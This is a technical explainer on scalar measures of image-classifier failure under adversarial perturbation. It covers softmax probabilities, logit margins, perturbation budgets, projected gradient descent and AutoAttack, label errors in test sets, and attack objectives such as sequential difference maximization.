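# Scalar measures of classifier failure under perturbed and adversarial inputs

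## What is being measured, and the numbers in use

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and they can be very accurate on ordinary inputs. But in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can change a network's answer. Researchers have since found the same weakness in classifiers of sound, text and malware, and have proposed hundreds of defences. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that many of these defences did not work and that their inventors had overestimated how robust the defended networks were.

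Several numbers can be overestimated: the probability that the network gives to the right answer, the gap between its scores, the distance to the nearest mistake, and the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. These measures can disagree badly. For example, one classifier described below is useless but gets a perfect score on one of them.

### From input to predicted class

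The classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel and colour, usually scaled between 0 and 1. In CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so 3,072 values. The network turns this list, x, into K raw scores called logits, z_1 to z_K, one for each class. Logits can be negative and need not add up to a fixed total.

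The softmax function turns logits into something that looks like a probability distribution:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Every p_k is positive, and they sum to one. By convention, people read p_k as the chance that the input belongs to class k, though the formula doesn't guarantee that it matches how often the classifier is right. The predicted class is the one with the largest p_k, which is also the one with the largest logit.

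Take a picture of a cat, a network with three classes, and a slightly altered copy of the picture:

| | Cat (true class) | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, original | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Softmax probabilities, original | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Logits, altered copy | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Softmax probabilities, altered copy | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

The network classifies the original as "cat" and the copy as "dog". The correct-class probability p_y, the softmax probability of the true label y, falls from 0.67 to 0.38. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of p_y, so it rises from 0.41 to 0.97. Training aims to make this loss small on the training data. The logit margin m, the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, falls from 1.0 to −0.3. A negative margin means the answer is wrong, but a p_y of 0.38 does not, because "cat" would still be the answer if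 dog and truck each had a probability of 0.31. The top-class probability, the largest of the three regardless of class, falls from 0.67 to 0.51.

### Perturbations, budgets and what counts as an error

The perturbation, δ, is the difference between the altered copy and the original. Without a limit on δ, the attack would be trivial, since an attacker could paste in a photograph of a real dog. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget ε, the largest change they allow, and measure the size of a change with a norm. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

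A claim of robustness applies to a specific norm and ε. The usual CIFAR-10 budget in the maximum norm is 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets each of an image's 3,072 values change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in which image files store brightness. Changing every value by that amount produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the common Euclidean budget of 0.5. Conversely, changing a single value by 0.5 just fits the Euclidean budget but is about 16 times the maximum-norm budget. The public leaderboard RobustBench therefore keeps separate lists for different norms and budgets. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models there under the maximum norm at 8/255, 20 under the Euclidean norm at 0.5, and 30 for the much larger ImageNet images at 4/255.

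Every budget ε assumes that changes within it leave the true class unchanged, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). This assumption fails if ε is too large. Noise of 0.2 in the maximum norm makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, and at 0.5 an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier could do better than guess. Carlini and colleagues also acknowledge that norm limits are a poor model of real attackers, who have no reason to respect them. They defend the practice by arguing that a classifier that fails inside a small norm ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That seems right, and it makes the test more useful for finding weaknesses than for certifying robustness.

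An adversarial example is an input changed within the budget so that the classifier gets it wrong. Many papers require that the classifier got the original right, while others count any change of the predicted class, even if the original prediction was wrong. If the network already misclassifies an input, the error is present at zero distance under the first convention, but under the second the attacker must still change the predicted class.

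Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs it gets right. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the budget also allows no change at all, but it can be much lower. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examine an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

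Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example. It depends on which inputs count as attacked. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack causes errors on 360 of those. Robust accuracy is 54%. The attack success rate is 40% if only the 900 count as attacked, and 46% if the tester attacks all 1,000 and counts the 100 existing errors as successes.

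When a classifier is tested with several attacks, reporting each result separately can overstate its robustness. If two attacks each break 40 of 100 correctly classified images, 60 survive each attack, but only 20 survive both if the attacks break different images. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for the worst case on each image, so that an image counts as robust only if it survives every attack. This has become common practice. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for instance, reports such a combined figure alongside the results of each attack.

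### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can check every perturbation. Even if each of the 3,072 values could only go up or down by the full budget, there would be 2^3072 combinations, a number with 925 digits. Random sampling is little help when failures are rare. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion. Attackers instead use the network's gradients to guide their search.

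A gradient shows how fast some quantity rises as each pixel value increases. The search usually uses the gradient of cross-entropy, a smooth substitute for the error, and raising cross-entropy is the same as lowering p_y. The gradient of the error itself gives no direction, because a prediction is either right or wrong and so the error stays flat almost everywhere and then jumps.

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made popular. For the maximum norm, it runs as follows.

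1. Start near the input, either at x itself or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, leaving the network's weights alone.
3. Step uphill: move every value by a fixed amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project back into the budget: return any value that has strayed further than ε from the original to the edge of the allowed range, and keep all values between 0 and 1.

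The search then repeats from the second step. Each update is x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(∇L)], where L is the loss and Π is the projection. The method is called "descent" because it decreases the negative of the loss, which increases the loss itself. With a Euclidean budget, the step follows the gradient instead of its sign, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε.

A common step size is ε/10. If ε is 0.031 and the gradient is always positive, a pixel value that starts at 0.500 reaches 0.531 after ten steps, and the projection then keeps it from going higher. PGD-20 and PGD-100 are runs of 20 and 100 steps. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε. Carlini and colleagues warn that its inventors never meant it as a serious test of robustness.

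### Why a failed search proves nothing

A successful attack proves that an input is fragile, since anyone can run the network on the altered image and confirm the error. If an attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist that the search missed with its particular starting points and number of steps. Measured robust accuracy can therefore count fragile inputs as robust but never robust inputs as fragile, so it is an upper bound on the true value for the tested images.

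Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think the bound was not very loose. When they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This suggested that other gradient-based searches would not do much better. The researchers acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist.

Stronger attacks have repeatedly shown that reported robustness was overestimated. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built new attacks that succeeded every time, showing that the networks had not become robust. In 2019, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* lowered the bound given by PGD by over 22% in its most extreme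 case. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a fixed package, AutoAttack, and ran it on more than 50 published models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. RobustBench now uses AutoAttack as its standard test, though Croce and Hein called it a minimal test and not the ultimate attack.

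*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing an attack by altering the defended network so that it certainly has adversarial examples, then running the original attack on the altered network. If the attack fails to find them, its failure on the original network is weak evidence of robustness. An attack that passes the test may still miss adversarial examples in the original network.

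Measured accuracy depends on the evaluation protocol. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of AutoAttack's components and used a quarter of the test images, and its accuracies were about 0.5% above those on RobustBench. That difference is small, but it matters when comparing models with similar accuracies. An attack that ignores the defence can cause a far larger error. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that its defended network has 68.25% accuracy at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 and still has 58.62% at 20/255 against a PGD attacker who does not know about the defence. It rightly labels these figures an upper bound.

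A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes one method, which passes a range of possible values for every pixel through the network and checks that the lowest possible score for the true class is still higher than the highest possible score for any other class. If it is, no perturbation within the budget can cause a misclassification. The true robust accuracy on the tested images lies between the share proved robust and the share still classified correctly under attack.

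### Three jobs for one number

Researchers use a scalar for one of three purposes, and arguments about which measure is best often go wrong because people have different purposes in mind.

One use of a scalar measure is as the objective of a search. PGD maximizes the cross-entropy loss because it has a usable gradient. The loss need not mean anything to a human reader, but raising it must lead to errors, which does not always happen. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that common attacks overestimate robustness because the loss they maximize differs from the classification error.

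Another use of a scalar measure is to flag individual inputs that the classifier may have misclassified. When a deployed classifier labels a new photograph, its operator wants a number that tends to be lower when the label is wrong, so that a person can check the doubtful cases. That number has to be available immediately.

Robust accuracy summarises a whole model but doesn't show how narrowly each input passed or failed. Carlini and colleagues list two other common measures. The first takes the worst loss within the perturbation budget for each input and averages it over the data. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this average is one minus robust accuracy. If the loss is cross-entropy, which has no upper bound, a few confident errors can dominate the average. The second measure uses no budget and averages, over inputs, the size of the smallest perturbation that produces an error.

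A number that needs the true label y can be used only for jobs where y is known. Someone testing a network on a labelled data set knows y, and so does an attacker who starts from his own photograph of a cat, but the operator of a deployed classifier does not. The operator therefore cannot use p_y, cross-entropy or the logit margin as an alarm, but can use the top-class probability. This is the simplest confidence score, meaning a number computed without the true label that should be lower when the prediction is wrong.

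Replacing the true class y with the predicted class turns the margin into the difference between the two largest logits. This is never negative, so its sign no longer shows whether the prediction is correct. Confidence levels are also not comparable between models. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks typically have 60–70% confidence on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95% or more for many standard networks. An alarm triggered by confidence below 0.8 would therefore flag a typical correct prediction from the robust networks but not from those standard networks.

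A measure that ignores the true label can also mislead about a whole model. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, define robustness as the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything never changes its prediction, so no classifier is more robust by this measure. Fawzi and colleagues note this case and treat accuracy and robustness as separate properties, so anyone who quotes the average distance has to quote the error rate with it.

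| Family | Example | What it takes as input | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Correct-class probability p_y, cross-entropy | One input, its true label, all logits | How much of the total probability does the right answer get? |
| Margin | Logit margin m | One input, its true label, the correct logit and its strongest rival | Is the prediction wrong, and by what gap in score? |
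| Distance | Size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error | One input, a norm, a search or proof; the true label, unless any change of prediction counts | How far away is the nearest error? |
| Failure probability | Chance that a random perturbation causes an error | One input, its true label, a stated distribution of perturbations | How common are errors nearby? |
| Label-free score | Top-class probability | One input and the network's outputs | Should someone distrust this answer? |
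| Model-level summary | Robust accuracy | A labelled test set, a norm and budget, an attack or proof | How often does the model hold up? |

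## What the correct-class probability says about an error

A network classifies a picture of a cat correctly if it gives "cat" a high enough probability, and misclassifies it if that probability is low enough. In between, the result depends on how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes.

### Two thresholds

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, state two guarantees for a classifier with K classes:

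- If p_y is above 1/2, the prediction is right.
- If p_y is below 1/K, the prediction is wrong.

The probabilities sum to one, so if the true class has more than half, every other class has less than half and the prediction is correct. If the true class has less than 1/K, the other K − 1 classes share more than (K − 1)/K. Their average is then above 1/K, so at least one of them has a higher probability than the true class, and the prediction is wrong. This holds whether or not the network is well trained or calibrated, and for altered images as well as originals. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss below 0.69 therefore guarantees a correct prediction, and a loss above 2.30 guarantees a wrong one.

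Between 1/K and 1/2, the same p_y can go with either outcome, as these ten-class examples show:

| p_y | How the other nine classes share the rest | Largest rival | Prediction | Logit margin m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | One class takes almost all of it | 0.55 | Wrong | −0.20 |
| 0.45 | Equally | 0.061 | Right | 2.00 |
| 0.15 | One class takes almost all of it | 0.85 | Wrong | −1.73 |
| 0.15 | Equally | 0.094 | Right | 0.46 |

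Ranking these cases by p_y puts a wrong answer at 0.45 ahead of a right answer at 0.15. Cross-entropy has the same defect, because it gives the wrong answer a lower loss (0.80) than the right one (1.90).

With ten classes, a correct-class probability between 0.1 and 0.5 can accompany either a right or a wrong prediction. With a thousand classes, this uncertain range widens to between 0.001 and 0.5. *$TCP_\alpha$* (2026), a paper on confidence scores for music classifiers, points out that the guarantee is therefore weakest when there are many classes.

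How much this matters depends on how many predictions fall inside the band. Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between right and wrong predictions when they plotted p_y for a network trained on CIFAR-10. They suggest that this is because modern networks are overconfident and tend to put nearly all the probability on one class, right or wrong. If so, more predictions should fall inside the band for less confident networks, such as the robust ones that Salvatore and colleagues examined.

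### The link to the logit margin

The logit margin m has no uncertain band, because its sign shows whether the prediction is right. To see how p_y relates to it, divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_y):

p_y = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(z_k − z_y)), where the sum runs over all the wrong classes k.

The strongest rival's logit is z_y − m, so that class contributes exp(−m) to the sum. Every other wrong class contributes more than zero and at most exp(−m). The whole sum therefore lies between exp(−m) and (K − 1)exp(−m), which gives

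1 / (1 + (K − 1)exp(−m)) ≤ p_y ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

p_y sits at the lower bound when all the wrong classes tie, and close to the upper bound when one of them takes almost everything that is left. Setting m to 0, the point at which the prediction changes, returns 1/K and 1/2.

An adversarial attack that searches for the smallest change that causes an error stops just past m = 0, where p_y must be between roughly 1/K and 1/2. The smallest successful perturbations therefore end up in this band, even though it may be nearly empty for ordinary test images.

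For a margin of 1, p_y can be anything from about 0.23 to 0.73 with ten classes, and from about 0.003 to 0.73 with a thousand. The upper bound does not change because it describes the case where only one other class has non-negligible probability, while the lower bound falls because more classes share the probability.

The inequality can also be turned round to show what a known p_y implies about the margin:

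ln(p_y / (1 − p_y)) ≤ m ≤ ln(p_y / (1 − p_y)) + ln(K − 1).

The quantity on the left is the log-odds of the true class. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, prove the same bounds with the signs reversed. They wanted to train networks on the margin but found this unstable, because the margin's gradient jumps whenever the highest-scoring wrong class changes. The log-odds is a smooth substitute that depends on every logit.

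The substitute can be off by as much as ln(K − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. With a thousand classes, the correct class's logit may need to exceed the largest other logit by 6.9 before p_y is certain to exceed 1/2. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) reduces the error by multiplying all logits by a number t before taking exponentials and dividing the final result by t. The largest possible error is then ln(K − 1)/t, or 0.22 for ten classes and t = 10. But a larger t brings back the abrupt gradient changes that the substitute was meant to avoid.

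With two classes, ln(K − 1) is zero and the two bounds coincide, so p_y = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) exactly. This increases with m, so p_y and the margin rank all inputs identically, and p_y crosses 1/2 where the prediction changes. Neither property is guaranteed with three or more classes.

### Dividing by the top-class probability

To repair this, Corbière and colleagues also propose dividing p_y by the top-class probability. The ratio is 1 when the prediction is right, because the two probabilities are then the same, and below 1 when it is wrong. The only exception is when the correct class ties for first place and the classifier picks another class, which also gives a ratio of 1.

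The ratio does not depend on how probability is divided among the weaker classes, because its two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. It equals exp(m) when the prediction is wrong and 1 when it is right. The two wrong predictions in the table have ratios of 0.82 and 0.18.

But the ratio no longer distinguishes between correct predictions. It is 1 whether p_y is 0.99 or 0.15, although the margin is at least 4.6 in the first case and at most 0.46 in the second. If a perturbation weakens a correct prediction, the ratio stays at 1 until the prediction fails. That is a serious loss for robustness testing, which is often concerned with how close a correct prediction is to failing. Someone who has the logits and the true label can use m instead, which separates correct from incorrect predictions and also varies within each group.

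The ratio also leaves no gap between right and wrong predictions, because an error can score 0.999 when the top class is only slightly more probable than the correct one. For errors only, *TCP_α* divides the correct-class probability p_y by the sum of p_y, the top-class probability and a constant α. Errors then score below 1/2, even when α is zero and regardless of the number of classes, while correct predictions still score 1. This doesn't help a tester who has the label, because computing the score already requires checking whether the prediction is right.

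The gap could help a second network learn to predict the score without seeing the label. Corbière and colleagues trained such networks on p_y and on the ratio, and expected the ratio to be harder to learn because every correct prediction has the same target. Networks trained on the ratio picked out errors slightly worse than those trained on p_y on CIFAR-10 (48.78% against 49.94%, on a measure where 100% is perfect) and slightly better on road scenes in which the network classifies every pixel (51.35% against 50.51%).

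### Wrong and ambiguous labels

*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) restates the two guarantees with the added condition that the example is properly labelled. Without that condition, a p_y above 1/2 shows only that the network's prediction matches the recorded label, and a p_y below 1/K shows only that the prediction differs from that label, so the prediction may still be correct.

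Test labels are wrong often enough to matter. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used image, text and audio test sets and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong. They first estimated the number of wrong labels with confident learning, which compares a network's probabilities with the recorded labels. They then selected that many examples, starting with those where the labelled class's probability was furthest below that of the most probable other class, and showed them to crowd workers. For the largest sets, they showed workers only a sample of the selected examples. Five workers judged each example, and the researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers endorsed it.

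The workers rejected 2,916 of the 5,440 suspect labels in ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in a thousand classes. Of the photographs with rejected labels, 1,428 clearly belonged to another class, 597 showed both the labelled class and the one the network predicted, and 293 showed neither. The workers reached no majority on the other 598. For CIFAR-10 they rejected only 54 of 275 labels, so in about four cases out of five the label was right and the network was wrong. These are minimum counts, since nobody checked the labels the method did not select.

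Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, checked all 50,000 ImageNet images, using trained annotators with suggestions from several models. They estimated that about 12% of the labels are wrong, twice the earlier minimum. They also reported that 3.8% of the images contain no object from any of the thousand classes.

They also found that 33.3% of the images have more than one valid label. One picture labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so a network that responds equally to the mouse and the keyboard cannot give either more than 1/2. A p_y of 0.45 would then reflect the single-label format more than any weakness of the network. The measured share of such images depends on how carefully annotators look, and earlier relabelling efforts put it between 11% and 21.6%.

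Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, averaged p_y for each ImageNet validation image over 66 classifiers and selected the 3.8% with the lowest averages. By Volkov and colleagues' annotations, 58% of these images had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. All 66 classifiers got 1,892 images wrong. Among those with a settled annotation, 61% had wrong labels and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named anything present.

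So an image that looks extremely hard for every network is more likely to be mislabelled than hard. The same isn't true of a single network's errors in general. Guo found wrong labels in 28% of the images that ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassified. Wrong labels are also much rarer on CIFAR-10, where 0.8% of test labels differ from the most common answer of about 50 people. That is far too few to explain a robust accuracy of 0%, though it could matter when two models' accuracies differ by less than a percentage point.

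A wrong label doesn't always produce a low p_y. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reviews a test set of 40,000 document pages and finds that 11.8% of the labels are wrong or doubtful. Confident learning, applied with eleven different models, estimated only 2.0% to 6.0%, and with its default settings it found less than a quarter of the bad labels. This may be partly because networks learn systematic labelling errors. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduce these errors more faithfully than smaller ones, so a network can assign a high p_y to a wrong label.

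### When p_y falls but the answer stands

Suppose that all labels are correct and a perturbation lowers p_y from 0.99 to 0.55. The cross-entropy loss rises from 0.01 to 0.60, but the prediction stays correct because p_y is still above 1/2. If this happened to every image in a test set, accuracy would stay at 100%. Now suppose that p_y falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and a single other class holds nearly all the remaining probability. The loss rises only from 0.67 to 0.71, but the prediction is now wrong. The first change would therefore raise the average loss under attack much more than the second, although only the second would lower robust accuracy.

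p_y can fall even while the true class's margin over the most probable wrong class grows. With ten classes, a drop from 0.99 to 0.55 is large enough to rule this out, because the bounds imply that the margin has shrunk by at least 2.2. With a thousand classes, the same drop is compatible with a larger margin. In an extreme case, a single wrong class holds nearly all of the remaining 0.01 before the change, so the margin is about 4.6. Afterwards, all 999 wrong classes share the remaining 0.45 equally, and the margin is about 7.1. The probability lost by the true class has gone to the other 998 classes, which had almost none before.

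A perturbation can also cause an error while raising p_y, the probability of the true class. Suppose a ten-class network assigns 0.15 to the true class and about 0.094 to each of the others. If a perturbation changes this to 0.45 for the true class and 0.55 for one other class, p_y triples but the prediction becomes wrong. A search that only minimizes p_y would move away from this error.

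## Lowering the correct-class probability as a search goal

Developers who test their own network know the labels and can compute gradients, so they can search within the perturbation budget for the altered image with the lowest correct-class probability, p_y. Projected gradient descent (PGD) on cross-entropy is one such search. If the network still classifies the resulting image correctly, the developers count the original image as having survived the attack.

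### Raising a ceiling

The search uses the correct-class probability, p_y, as a smooth substitute for the error, which is either 0 or 1 and so has no slope to follow. Training makes the same substitution through cross-entropy, −log p_y, and there a low enough average loss guarantees a low error rate. When a prediction is wrong, p_y is at most 1/2, so cross-entropy is at least 0.69. Cross-entropy divided by 0.69 is therefore never less than the error. If this ratio averages 0.05 over the training images, the network misclassifies at most 5% of them.

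Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that minimizing an upper bound on classification error, such as cross-entropy, limits the error, but maximizing that bound does not necessarily increase the error. An attack could therefore find the highest cross-entropy in the entire perturbation budget and still leave the prediction correct.

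They illustrate this with two kinds of output. In one, the probabilities are almost uniform and the correct class is barely ahead. In the other, two classes share everything and the correct class is barely behind. With some numbers filled in:

| Output | Correct class | Largest rival | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost uniform, 10 classes | 0.11 | 0.10 | Right | 2.21 |
| Almost uniform, 1,000 classes | 0.0011 | 0.0010 | Right | 6.81 |
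| Split between two classes | 0.49 | 0.51 | Wrong | 0.71 |

An attacker maximizing cross-entropy who could reach both kinds of output would always choose the almost uniform one and so miss the error. Adding classes makes this worse, because the loss of the almost uniform output grows without limit while the loss of the even split stays near 0.69.

Robey and colleagues use an example small enough to solve by hand to show that a single classifier can produce both hypothetical outputs within one perturbation budget. The classifier takes two input values, x₁ and x₂, and has three classes with logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

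| | Change to (x₁, x₂) | Logits | p_y | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | (0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58 | Right |
| Lowest p_y | (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.38 | Right |
| Lowest margin | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.40 | Wrong |

Increasing x₂ lowers the correct class's logit. Changing x₁ raises one rival's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount, and for small changes the two effects on p_y nearly cancel. The lowest p_y therefore comes from using the whole budget on x₂. The margin depends only on the stronger rival, so a change to x₁ affects it as much as an equal change to x₂, and the best attack divides the budget equally between them. More steps or restarts would not help the search on p_y, because (0, 0.8) is its exact optimum.

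### High-loss inputs that the network still gets right

In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the same thing in a real network. They altered one CIFAR-10 image in two ways, each within the usual maximum-norm budget of 8/255. In the first copy, p_y was 30.25%, the most probable wrong class had 20.24%, and the other eight classes shared the remaining half, so the prediction was right. In the second copy, p_y was higher, at 34.74%, but the same wrong class had 57.45%, so the prediction was wrong. Cross-entropy was 1.196 for the failed attack and 1.057 for the successful one, so a search that maximises cross-entropy would have kept the failed attack.

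Liu and colleagues use the term "high-loss non-adversarial example" for a perturbed copy of an image that the network still classifies correctly, although its loss is higher than that of a successful adversarial example made from the same image. Because the loss is high only relative to that adversarial example, finding such cases requires a second attack for comparison.

The networks tested had undergone adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images and trains the network on the altered copies. On one of them, a ResNet-18 (a small standard network), PGD failed on 190 test images where the margin-based attack of Carlini and Wagner succeeded. Yet PGD's final cross-entropy loss on these images was higher than the other attack's by 0.105 on average, whereas a search that had simply run out of steps would tend to end with a lower loss. Because this figure is an average,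 some of the 190 may still be ordinary search failures.

The counts were similar with two other comparison attacks (213 and 173 images) and on two other networks (180 to 215). Liu and colleagues reported an incidence of 1.5–3%. A developer who relied on PGD alone would overestimate the robust accuracy of such a network by about that much, which can change the ranking of two closely matched models.

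### Aiming at the gap between two probabilities

Liu and colleagues propose maximising P_τ − p_y instead of just lowering p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class and P_τ is that of the most probable wrong class. The difference is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. It is −10 percentage points for the copy of their image that failed to fool the classifier and +23 for the copy that succeeded.

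Sequential difference maximization (SDM) attacks in stages, each starting where the last one ended. Its designers expected a direct search on P_τ − p_y to get stuck, because the directions that lower p_y and raise P_τ are related but not identical. The first stage only lowers p_y. Each later stage n uses the ratio of P_τ − p_y to the gap between P_τ and the nth largest probability. While the prediction is still right, this ratio is negative, and it moves towards zero if the nth largest probability falls.

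For the failed copy, the third largest probability is 9.83%, so the ratio in the third stage is −10.01/10.41, or −0.96. If the eight weaker classes were each 6.19%, the ratio would improve to −0.71 even though P_τ − p_y had not changed. The method thus depends on most of the freed probability going to the leading rival. A run of 500 steps repeats the five-stage cycle four times, with 25 steps per stage.

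Liu and colleagues tested the attack on networks trained with plain adversarial training or one of three variants, MART, HAT and LOAT. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-34 misclassified after each attack, at a budget of 8/255. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Attack | Plain | MART | HAT | LOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55 | 48.47 | 46.91 | 45.10 |
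| APGD on cross-entropy | 57.28 | 49.37 | 47.66 | 45.96 |
| Carlini–Wagner (margin) | 56.28 | 53.70 | 50.63 | 49.28 |
| SDM | 58.79 | 54.43 | 52.92 | 51.04 |
| AutoAttack | 58.70 | 55.10 | 53.24 | 51.39 |

SDM found 2.2 points more errors than PGD on the network trained with plain adversarial training and about 6 points more on each of the three variants. PGD had therefore overstated the robustness of the three variants relative to plain adversarial training. LOAT's lead over plain adversarial training was 11.5 points under PGD but 7.8 under SDM. On the three variants, the older margin attack had already found most of the extra errors, including nearly nine-tenths of them on MART.

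AutoAttack comes within 0.7 points of SDM on all four networks and beats it on three. Developers who already run AutoAttack would learn little about their model from SDM, but they would save time, since SDM takes 15–20% as long on CIFAR-10. On one ImageNet network, the two attacks caused errors on 70.31% and 70.52% of images, and SDM took 3 hours while AutoAttack took 112.

In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, APGD was slightly ahead of SDM from 16/255 upwards, for instance by 92.93% to 92.63%, although they write that SDM was the strongest attack at every budget they tried. At budgets that large, nearly every image fails, so the choice of goal hardly matters. They chose SDM's division into cycles and stages by trial, partly on the same networks they then used for the comparison. They list this reliance on trial as the method's main limitation, though with 20 steps or more the alternatives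 they tried differed by less than 0.2 points on average.

### What p_y is still good for

The margin attack and PGD each find errors that the other misses. On the plainly trained ResNet-34, both succeeded on 54.71% of the test images, PGD alone on another 1.84%, and the margin attack alone on another 1.57%. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin would therefore lose about as many errors as it gained. Running both attacks and keeping the worse result for each image gives a success rate of 58.12%, close to SDM's 58.79%.

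These two attacks differ in both their goal and how they move through the budget. In an earlier version of the work, *Sequential Difference Maximization*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison by running APGD once with cross-entropy and once with a loss built from differences between logits, on the larger WideResNet-28-10. Under the maximum norm, switching from cross-entropy to the logit-difference loss raised the error rate from 46.81% to 50.36% on the MART network and from 49.61% to 52.86% on one trained with TRADES, another variant of adversarial training. On the HAT network it made almost no difference (47.04% and 47.08%). Under a Euclidean budget of 1.0, cross-entropy found more errors on HAT (75.12% against 74.22%) and on LOAT (74.90% against 73.99%).

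The better goal depends on the network and the norm, and a developer can't know in advance which it will be. SDM keeps p_y as the goal of its first stage. Liu and colleagues argue that lowering p_y first narrows the region that the later stages must search. Robey and colleagues' argument doesn't contradict this. Lowering p_y below 1/K guarantees an error, so a search on p_y goes wrong only when the budget runs out before that point.

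### Class drift

With a thousand classes, the probability that the correct class loses can spread across many wrong ones. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) study attacks that have access to the network's output probabilities but not its gradients. Such an attack tries a small random change, keeps it if the correct-class probability p_y falls, and repeats this thousands of times. One accepted change may help one wrong class and the next a different one, so no single wrong class overtakes the correct one. Tariolle and Yger call this class drift.

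Tariolle and Yger measured how much lowering the correct-class probability, as a search goal, weakens an attack. They ran Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image, on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With cross-entropy as the goal and 15,000 steps, the attack succeeded on 85.0% of images, compared with 98.7% with the logit margin. The margin is Square Attack's standard goal, so the 85.0% figure describes a weakened version of the attack. Tariolle and Yger replaced the margin because it already tracks the highest-scoring wrong class, which would have masked the benefit of the remedy they wanted to test.

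The attack recovered nearly all of the difference when it lowered p_y briefly, then picked the most probable wrong class and raised that class's probability for the rest of the run. With cross-entropy, this succeeded on 98.0% of images. Varying the switch point between 5 and 500 steps made no significant difference.

Success depended heavily on the choice of rival. In a shorter test of 10,000 steps on 100 images, the attack on cross-entropy succeeded 81% of the time without a fixed rival, 94% with the leading rival and 53% with a random one. For SimBA, a simpler attack that normally aims to lower p_y, the figures were 43%, 70% and 14%. Targeting one class therefore helps only if the attack can readily reach it. The runner-up on the unaltered image was nearly always good enough, so a developer could choose the rival before the attack starts.

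Most of the benefit came from ResNet-50. On the other four ordinary networks, Square Attack succeeded on every image with either method, and SimBA gained 1 to 6 points. A third attack, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, gained nothing from a fixed rival on any network and lost 8 points on one.

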